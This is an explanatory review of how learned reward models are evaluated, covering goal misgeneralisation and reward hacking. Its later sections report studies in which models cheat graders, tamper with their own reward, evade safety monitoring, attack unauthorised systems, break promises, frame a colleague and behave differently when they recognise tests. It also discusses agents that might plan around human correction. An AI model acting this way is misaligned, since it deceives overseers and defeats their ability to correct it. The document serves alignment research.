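Training a policy on the reward and judging the result is a much more direct test. Skalse and colleagues point out that this test is expensive and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Many teams therefore choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark and hope the score predicts how well the policy will perform.

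Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested that hope. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the answers for each model. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. To measure the loss from training on a proxy, they adapted a definition of regret from theoretical work, including a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues. For example, if training on the true reward raises the true score from 2 to 6 and training on the proxy raises it to 5, the proxy achieves 75 percent of the possible gain.

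Proxy reward models with higher benchmark accuracy generally produced better policies, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy could produce very different ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted policy quality better when the test included more answers to each prompt. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy toward very good answers and the reward model has to rank those correctly.

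*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Five categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores. The best model in the paper scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

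They then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and 17 to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In the PPO experiment, very low benchmark scores were a warning sign of a poor policy, but reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. If the reward model came from a different language model than the policy did, a top score often brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than use the finished reward model.

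Other benchmarks cover long documents, images and mathematical reasoning, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which of two generally good answers suits a particular user. *R-Align* (2026) checks both the choice and the reasons when a reward model explains its choice in writing.

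| Score | Correlation with results when picking the best answer | Correlation with results after training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original RewardBench, in Wen and colleagues' experiment | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | Weak |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy with a check of the reasons, in *R-Align* | Not reported here | 0.95 on one benchmark |

A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The experiments used different tasks and two kinds of correlation, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful. The correlations for Personalized RewardBench are low, but those for two older sets of personal preferences are even lower, below 0.15. The *R-Align* result suggests that a reward model can choose correctly for bad reasons, and that these reasons start to matter when the policy changes.

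A more accurate judge can even produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, either by reasoning first or by answering immediately. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test. But when both kinds supplied new comparisons during policy training, those that answered immediately produced policies that wrote better in seven of eight matched settings. In another test, which used versions of one judge saved at several stages of its training, the version with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than the final version with 82.3 percent.

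These tests measured writing quality with a language model that had learned from votes on Reddit stories and answered without reasoning. It may simply have favored the same stories as the judges that also answered without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model, it preferred the stories from the immediate-answer method in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive. A policy can also score highly while writing repetitive stories. In one setting, 94 percent of the top-rated policy's stories began with the same line. A reader might well have liked one of these stories but would have noticed the repetition at once after seeing ten.

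### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

An agent that trained while people were correcting its reward may behave well even if the final reward is poor. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that testing only this agent doesn't show that a reward function has been learned, because the feedback may only have guided one policy past its mistakes.

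They tested this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and a simulated judge. After the original agent had finished training, they froze the learned reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. With the number of comparisons held fixed, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of feedback made that agent better but the new agents worse.

This is probably because the well-practised agent soon ran well, so nearly all the comparisons were between good clips. The reward model therefore learned little about the stages between flailing and running, which a new agent has to go through first. With less practice, the original agent produced a wider mix of clips. The effect did not appear in a very small environment, so it may depend on the task.

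In another experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents seldom visited the other room, so the reward model's scores there were mostly guesses, and some were very high. Some new agents did better than the original agents, but about as many did substantially worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, the false high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents did about equally well with one reward model or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the benefit of averaging.

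Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents had also learned to exploit frozen rewards, but Ye and Benton's later story judges could train a new policy. Training a fresh agent on a learned reward therefore doesn't always fail, but anyone who wants to reuse a reward needs to test it this way. The test also has to use situations unlike those in training. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that closely matched the true reward on its training data but relied on the wrong part of the image. In a new version of the game, it would have sent the agent toward an object that destroyed the goal.

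### Trade-offs in ordinary situations

A reward can pass all these tests and still be unnatural, as with the checklist that counts a broken heirloom bowl and a stray teaspoon as one fault each. A test of naturalness has to compare the reward's trade-offs with the ones people make outside rating tasks.

One way to test this is to find the point at which people are indifferent between two accidents. Suppose a family would forgive a robot for losing 30 teaspoons about as readily as for breaking the bowl. The reward model should then give both accidents about the same score, whereas the checklist would treat losing just one teaspoon as equal to breaking the bowl. Researchers could work out the family's trade-off from ordinary choices, such as what they lock away before a party and what they leave out, to avoid testing how people behave as raters.

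Matching trade-offs may still not be enough. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single number for each outcome discards the hierarchy among people's values. For example, one parent may want a clear table so that a child can do homework there, while another simply likes clear tables, and both would rank most evenings the same way. If the child starts doing homework upstairs, the first parent stops caring about the table, but a reward fitted to the earlier evenings cannot predict that. A reward model that sees enough context could learn this exception, but only if the feedback includes such cases.

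A natural reward should also give the same ranking when someone describes a situation in different words. Across cultures, it should match the rankings of the people who live there. If people in two countries rank the options in a case the same way but the reward model reverses the order in translation, the model is wrong. No single ranking can match both countries when their people disagree.

### Values inherited from the language model

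Engineers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on human comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the original model's values remain after this training.

They studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons. The one based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

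The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models favoured words about communion (relationships with others), such as "friends" and "family". On average, the top ten answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. The preferences reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as one would expect if they reflect values and not just how common the words are.

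Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models from both families, Gemma and Llama, on identical data. The gap narrowed as training went on, and narrowed further with more comparisons. With about 100,000 comparisons it largely disappeared, though a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

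One-word answers are very different from ordinary decisions, and the experiment didn't measure which family is closer to what people value. But it does show that identical human feedback can produce rewards with different values. At least one of the two rewards must therefore have values that differ from those of the people who gave the feedback, for a reason unrelated to those people.

This weakens the case for Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model and the policy from the same language model. Doing so improves benchmark results, but both would start with the same bias, so a policy that already leans toward "freedom" would train on a reward with the same leaning. Engineers could check for this by training reward models from two model families on the same comparisons and having people judge the cases where their rewards disagree most.

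### Human-like generalisation

People can't give feedback on every case, so a natural reward also has to extend their judgements to new cases roughly as they would. That depends on which cases the agent treats as similar.

Suppose people give "steal sweets" a morality score of 10 out of 100 and "share sweets" a score of 90, and the agent has to predict the score for "take a neighbour's bicycle". It averages the known scores, weighted by each action's similarity to the new one. If it judges similarity as people do, it might give stealing a weight of 0.9 and sharing a weight of 0.1, and so predict a score of 18. If it considers the two equally similar to the new action, because both are about sweets, it predicts 50 and may not avoid taking the bicycle.

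Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used 50 short descriptions of actions to test whether this matters. People rated how similar the actions were to each other and scored each one on ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness. Various language models also rated the similarity of the actions. For each language model, a simple learning program used that model's ratings to learn people's scores by trial and error on 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

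The closer a model's similarity ratings were to people's, the better the program chose, both while learning and on the new actions. With more human-like ratings, it also chose fewer immoral actions while learning, which matters for an agent that learns in someone's home. In a control test, the program had to learn the number of letters in each description. Human-like similarity ratings were not the best for this task, so they do not make every kind of learning easier.

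Similarity to people did not significantly help the program predict how difficult new actions were. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the individual, and they had averaged the scores of 20 raters. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the experiment cannot show whether the same similarities would help with the values of people elsewhere. The program also kept its similarities fixed, whereas training a reward model on feedback can change what it treats as similar. The experiment still provides some of the best evidence on naturalness, because it measures how human judgements extend to cases without feedback.

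### Whose values, when people disagree

When raters want different things, averaging their answers amounts to deciding whose wishes count, although it may not look like it.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the policy initially gives both answers equally often, training with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 makes it give A 98 percent of the time, even though only 60 percent of people prefer it. The fitted reward also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so A would get the higher reward even if the 60 percent hardly cared and the 40 percent found it offensive.

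An overall accuracy figure can hide this. In the earlier example, where 85 percent of people like long answers, a reward model that always prefers long ones scores 85 percent, even though it is wrong every time for the other 15 percent of people. Reporting accuracy separately for each person or group would reveal the problem with little extra work, as long as the data records who made each judgment.

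One option is to have the reward model learn each user's preferences, which works for matters of taste such as length. The low correlations for Personalized RewardBench suggest that tests of this ability still poorly predict how the trained policy will perform. Individual rewards don't settle disputes over matters that affect other people, such as what a chatbot says about a third person. Someone has to choose a rule for those, such as following the majority or avoiding anything that any group strongly objects to. More feedback can show how people are divided, but it doesn't determine which rule to use.

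The choice of raters matters before any of these tests, because a learned reward reflects the people who gave the feedback, such as Reddit voters or contractors. With contractors, it also reflects their instructions. Continuous feedback can make the raters less representative if the people who keep answering differ from those who stopped.

### Live feedback against the alternatives

Testing whether continuous human feedback gives more reliable and natural values requires comparing it with a fixed dataset, a hand-written reward and written principles. Researchers have made some of these comparisons, mostly with simulated judges and almost entirely on reliability.

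Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, come closest. They used four simulated tasks with hand-written rewards that sound reasonable but go wrong:

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewarded average speed | Blocked a slip road so that other cars couldn't join |
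| Setting pandemic rules | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules even when infections were low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Put too much weight on the cost of treatment | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Never watered them all |

Their method keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a simulated judge compares the current agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be quite poor. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method is designed to leave the reward unchanged. If the ranking is wrong, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raising it for the better one. These restrictions weaken over time, in case the hand-written reward has other kinds of error.

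The repaired reward matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, including a reward learned from scratch with comparisons collected during training. After two updates, it was clearly ahead on three tasks and level with the reward learned from scratch on the motorway task. The repaired rewards also worked when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to train new agents. Optimising them for longer did not reduce performance in the motorway or pandemic tasks, but performance eventually got worse in the insulin task.

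This is good evidence that combining live feedback with a hand-written reward can work better than using either alone. But all the feedback came from a program that knew the true reward. The program made random mistakes, mostly on close calls, and these may not resemble the mistakes people make. The experiment also did not test whether the learned reward was natural.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) looks at trade-offs more directly, again in a simulation. It compares a policy learned from simulated human rewards in many situations with the best policy that uses one fixed set of weights for all of them. After 20,000 rounds, the learned policy's average shortfall from the ideal was about a fifteenth of the fixed policy's. But in 20 of 60 situations where the simulated people never rewarded carrying out the task, the learned policy still carried it out more often than the fixed one did.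 Each situation had come up only about 140 times. Feedback can teach a policy exceptions that a simple formula misses, but the policy learns rare ones slowly, and a written rule could state some of them from the start.

Asghari and colleagues' online method needed about a tenth as many choices as offline training on a fixed dataset. The closest evidence on written principles is Ye and Benton's experiment, in which a judge that kept learning from an expert's critiques did far better than grading instructions that nobody updated. Both studies used language models to simulate the human feedback.

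None of these experiments compares all four approaches on one task, and none combines real people, a reliability test and a test of naturalness. An experiment that did so could run as follows:

1. Choose a task in which people have real preferences, such as planning a family's week, and give each approach the same starting model and the same number of human hours. Hours spent writing rewards or principles count too.
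2. Train several agents with each approach, because a single run may be lucky.
3. Freeze each reward and use it to train fresh agents.
4. Have people who gave no feedback compare the agents' work in new situations, without knowing which approach produced it.
5. Compare each reward's trade-offs with choices that similar people make in daily life, and repeat this with different wording and in several countries.
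6. Ask the users again a month later, and report the results separately for groups that disagree.

The judging would be affordable, at about 160 hours of work. Detecting that people prefer one approach over another 55 percent of the time takes roughly 800 comparisons, so testing all six pairs of the four approaches would take about 4,800, at two minutes each. The repeated training runs would cost more.

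If live feedback did better with the original agents but worse with the fresh ones, its advantage would come from correcting an agent as it learns, so people would have to keep giving feedback. If it did better with both, but its trade-offs were no closer to people's than those of written principles, it would be more reliable but no more natural.

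## Testing whether the agent has adopted the intended goal

An agent trained on a learned reward may still end up pursuing a different goal, even if the reward passes every test of reliability and naturalness. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward in the situations that come up, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the situation then changes and the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

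Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking because the agent does badly even by the reward it trained on. The boat that circled in the lagoon was reward hacking, since it got a high score from a bad reward.

### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The game generates many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

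People watching the training could not have noticed this, because every successful run looked right. If they began by thinking "get the coin" and "go right" were equally likely to be the agent's goal, they would still think so after a thousand successful runs, because an agent with either goal would have succeeded in all of them. If the coin is instead placed halfway along the level, an agent that wants the coin might miss it one time in ten, while an agent that wants to go right might miss it nine times in ten. If the agent misses the coin once, "go right" becomes 9 times as likely as "get the coin". If it misses the coin in three runs out of three, "go right" becomes 729 times as likely.

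Langosco and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to define the problem formally. They also checked that the agent was still pursuing some goal, since an agent that had forgotten how to jump would miss the coin too. In a small grid, they compared how well an agent's path fitted policies with a goal and policies without one. When the agent went to the place where its goal used to be, they calculated a 99.99 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. When it got stuck after starting from a new position, the probability was 7 percent.

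The coin agent's goal might have been to reach the wall rather than to go right. The researchers tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an engineer who looked only at those estimates would have misidentified the goal that the agent's actions served.

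Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find them throughout the level. More praise for reaching coins at the far right would not have had this effect. People who teach an agent therefore need to show it situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions.

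Tests also need to measure more than the success rate. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent continued right past coins, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

### A reward that users keep correcting

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton make an optimistic case for continuous feedback. They expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years, with rewards based on the effects of their actions. For example, a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps show what a fitness plan did, while a user who judges the plan in advance can reward only what they already believe in. A neural network would combine such measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and would be adjusted according to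 the user's satisfaction.

Suppose a fitness assistant's reward is half the change in steps plus half the change in sleep, both in standard units. The assistant recommends midnight walks, which raise steps by 2 and lower sleep by 1, for a reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network changes the weights to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep, and the same advice now gets a reward of −0.4. If the sensors take a reading every minute and the user comments once a week, each comment guides the agent's learning from about 10,000 readings, so a little human data could steer a great deal of autonomous learning.

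The user only has to report how they feel, without understanding the assistant's strategy. This would help with work that people can't assess in advance. The reward can also change as the user's life changes. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that makes paperclips, and suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole.

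The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues offer some support for continued human correction, since persistent reward hacking appeared only when people stopped correcting the reward. But Silver and Sutton have not tested their proposed adaptive reward network. They acknowledge that it cannot guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods. Correcting the reward isn't always enough to correct the agent's goal. In CoinRun the reward was right from the start, and the agent needed different experience to learn the intended goal.

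### Planning around correction

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give safe motives to agents that learn from reward, argued in 2025 that step-by-step correction will work for a while and then fail. At present, when an agent misbehaves, engineers change its reward or training environment and try again. The boat-racing agent could not anticipate such a change, but an agent that plans well in the real world could. If its goal differed from its engineers' goal, it would plan around their intervention, perhaps by behaving well until they could no longer stop it. In this way, the paperclip agent might keep its users from seeing any reason for concern until it was too late.

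Byrnes also questions whether the network could learn a good reward from user feedback at all. It can combine heart rate, steps and reported satisfaction in many ways, but perhaps a sufficiently capable agent could maximise any of these combinations by doing something terrible, such as forcing the user to exercise. In that case, adjusting the weights would only replace one dangerous reward with another.

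An agent can also know what people feel without caring about it, as a con artist does. An agent rewarded for approval has good reason to learn what upsets people, because this helps it predict their ratings. According to Byrnes, most people also have innate social drives, part of the brain's own reward system, that make them want to be liked and to follow norms for their own sake. An agent without such drives might be kind in the 95 percent of situations where kindness benefits it and stop in the other 5 percent.

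This argument is strong against the idea that approval automatically produces concern for others, but less decisive against human feedback in general, because nobody knows exactly how the brain produces social drives or what could replace them. Byrnes thinks that there is probably some combination of reward and training environment that would produce a compassionate agent, but that nobody has found it.

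### Reward as a builder of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner describes reward as something that arrives after an action during training and strengthens the computations that led to it. If people reward an agent for picking up rubbish, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, go to it and put it away. The agent may therefore come to seek rubbish rather than reward. Turner expects that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward itself.

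Turner and others think human values may develop in a similar way, as many learned habits that are each active in certain situations. Someone may care about tidiness at home and fairness at work without either serving an overall goal. If human values do develop this way, frequent feedback in many ordinary situations could give an agent values somewhat like ours. When a child shares a toy because a friend is sad, a parent's immediate praise strengthens the link between noticing sadness and helping. Praise a week later for a good average score would be much less specific.

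Byrnes agrees that agents need not want reward itself. People avoid addictive drugs they have never tried, even though the drugs would be very rewarding, because they use their current values to decide whether to take them. But Byrnes finds this worrying, because an agent could protect its current values from its engineers in the same way.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records a more direct objection to Turner's claim from the writer Gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. One plausible case is an agent that predicts the reward for each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest. The coin experiment also shows that Turner's account, even if it is right, doesn't make training safe, because the agent learned a habit instead of a desire for reward and the habit was still the wrong one.

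### Do values come from pretraining or from reward?

Byrnes's argument applies most directly to agents that learn nearly everything from reward. Language models first learn to predict human writing (pretraining), and Byrnes accepts that a chatbot may get some real friendliness from this. It is unclear how much of that friendliness survives later training.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They rewarded the models for passing automated tests, but left three loopholes that let incorrect programs pass. In one version, they described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on invented articles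 and other documents about the loopholes.

Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials in one test, but misbehaved at rates of 2.5 to 5.5 percent in three others. A comparison model trained the same way without the loopholes also got slightly worse, so cheating may not explain the whole change. When Golechha and colleagues combined the two versions of the experiment, the largest model misbehaved less than before.

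A larger experiment at Anthropic produced clearer results. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security exercises, the trained model attacked systems it had no permission to touch to get a better score, which the model from before this training never did. But where there was no clear grader, or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned.

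This suggests that reward can override what a model learned in pretraining in some situations and leave it largely intact in others. It fits Turner's view that values depend on context, although nobody intended these values. It also supports Byrnes's warning that an agent's good behaviour in most situations is weak evidence of how it will behave in the few where it would gain from behaving badly.

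Misbehaviour doesn't always spread, though. OpenAI looked for such spread in a version of its reasoning model o3 and found none, but that version had rarely succeeded in cheating during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a method called inoculation prompting partly prevents the spread. Engineers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so using it no longer means defying them. If the same rewarded act can have different effects depending on how the model understands it, then pretraining still matters during reinforcement learning, because it shapes that understanding.

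### Does the agent model its grader?

Training can strengthen only the thoughts an agent has. The CoinRun agent had no concept of a reward process, but a language model learns about graders, tests and AI training from the text it is trained on. It may consider what a grader wants before it answers. If this raises its score, training will make such thoughts more common.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this had happened to o3 during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities, before any safety training. The model's written reasoning increasingly referred to scoring and oversight that the task had not mentioned. It also searched more often for a grader in its computer environment. The increase also appeared in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

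A model might think about its grader without letting this affect what it does. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, therefore changed what saved versions of o3 believed about their grader:

1. They wrote two sets of realistic but false documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other, the leaders want the task finished and the grader rewards honesty.
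2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

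The researchers put these claims into training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested. They needed two copies because reading about honesty can make a model more honest, no matter who is described as valuing it. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common.

They also checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy favoured. Another team had trained the same open model to cheat. In the cheating version, the grader's supposed preference changed one feature of programming style by 86 points on average, compared with 33 in the original model.

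The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about what earns reward. It doesn't refute Turner's claim about what agents primarily value, because the method cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so released models may behave differently. Still, engineers can no longer assume that an agent will ignore the reward process just because reward works by strengthening habits.

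*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Suppose a model exaggerates how well its work went because this once impressed a grader. If this is a reflex, the model will keep exaggerating even when the user clearly dislikes it, whereas a model pursuing the user's approval would stop. The essay acknowledges that models adapt to graders but attributes many of the problems that users see to reflexes. One of the researchers who studied o3 replied that models also cheat fairly regularly in ordinary programming work. The distinction matters for continuous feedback because varied corrections might weaken a reflex but could teach a model that pursues approval to predict its judges better.

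### Does feedback arrive in time?

Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest for mistakes that people can undo. An agent that keeps learning after training gets no reward when it misses a coin, which gives it the experience its training lacked. Byrnes accepts this but makes an exception for irreversible acts and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. For example, a household robot that throws away a child's homework can learn from the resulting complaint, unless it has already disabled the button people use to complain.

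An agent could ask for help before it acts. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this in CoinRun, where the agent asks an expert what to do in unfamiliar situations. But the agent has to recognise that something has changed. If it has learned to ignore coins, a coin in a new place may not seem unusual. A fixed rule about which dangerous actions need approval is therefore safer.

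Qi and colleagues' model provides some evidence about whether agents would plan around correction. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. But Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. It worked around oversight while completing a task, but did not show the long-term resistance to retraining that Byrnes fears. An engineer who noticed the problem could still have corrected it.

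### Tests that separate goals

To find out which goal an agent has adopted, an engineer can list other goals that would have earned the same reward in training, then create situations in which they lead to different behaviour. For the robot that clears up a family's kitchen, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Example | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | Leave homework among the dirty dishes | The robot can't tell paper from rubbish |
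| Removed reward | Switch off the scoring and tell the robot | The robot doesn't believe it |
| Approval against benefit | Let the robot hide dirty plates where the family won't find them until tomorrow | The robot doesn't foresee that they will find them |
| Internal probe | Check whether its network distinguishes washed plates from hidden ones | The network has this information but doesn't use it |

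**Changed settings.** A test can also keep the same objects and change only the circumstances. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When they reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A household agent that learned to save money for a poor family might likewise keep saving after the family became rich.

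**Removed reward.** When an engineer removes the reward to test an agent's goal, they should also stop the agent from learning. Otherwise it may learn that good behaviour no longer earns reward, and the test will measure how fast it learns this rather than which goal it had at the start. Removing the reward can also make an agent look better than it is. Qi and colleagues' model appeared aligned without a grader but misbehaved when cheating could raise its score, so an engineer needs to test both situations. Anthropic has since added a pre-release test in which a model can complete a security exercise only by breaking the rules.

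A test that finds no misbehavior also needs enough trials to be meaningful. An agent that never misbehaves in 300 independent trials could still misbehave about 1 percent of the time, or 10,000 times in a million uses.

Suppose a tutoring agent can win students' approval by giving them the answer, or benefit them by helping them work it out, which prepares them for an exam. The engineer tests it with similar students in two conditions, one where they will rate it afterwards and one where they won't, and tells the agent which condition it is in. If it gives away the answer 50 percent of the time with ratings and 20 percent without, the prospect of a rating is influencing it. If the figure is 50 percent in both conditions, the agent may have a habit of pleasing people, or it may wrongly predict that giving answers helps them. Asking it to predict the students' exam results would help to separate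 these two explanations.

**Internal probes.** A probe is a small program that learns to read one kind of information from a network's internal activity, such as whether the network represents a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) mentions that Anthropic's monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't write down, but that information doesn't necessarily explain the model's actions. The coin agent's reward estimates, for example, peaked at a wall that it then walked through. Changing the internal activity and checking whether the behaviour also changes would provide stronger evidence.

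Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but searching it for signs of bad intent may miss many cases of reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

### When the agent recognises a test

All these tests become less informative if the agent recognises them and behaves differently as a result. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in five, the measured rate is 8 percent. If it recognises four in five, the measured rate is 2 percent. An engineer who sees the rate fall may conclude that the agent has improved when it has only become better at recognising tests.

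This is already a practical problem. OpenAI reported that while o3 was learning to reason, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the end of 2025, Hobbhahn reported that removing this awareness made models do more covert harm and that adding it made them do less. Højmark and colleagues also saw models treat a conflict between users and graders as a trap. One model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice, so it passed a test meant to detect models that act on what they think graders will reward.

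A model may still notice tests after it stops mentioning them. In one task, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of its capability training and its release, the share of answers in which it reasoned about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become more honest or had learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reported in 2026 that it said it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5.

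More training doesn't necessarily settle whether an agent has adopted the intended goal. Apollo Research points out that even a perfect grader can reward good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning, because the result is the same either way. When Anthropic reviewed security incidents involving its models in 2026, it found that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

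Engineers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, with the same tools, interruptions and untidy files. They can also measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, by telling some copies that they are in a test and comparing their results with those of copies that weren't told. They can run the tests throughout training, since the outputs of earlier versions may still include reasoning that later versions omit.

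When an agent learns from continuous feedback, engineers also need to keep some tests and probes entirely out of the feedback loop, and to replace any they have used for training. Training the agent on every mistake people find is usually a strength of this method. But if engineers train it on each test it fails, or against a probe that detected a problem, it may learn to pass that test or evade that probe without changing its goal.
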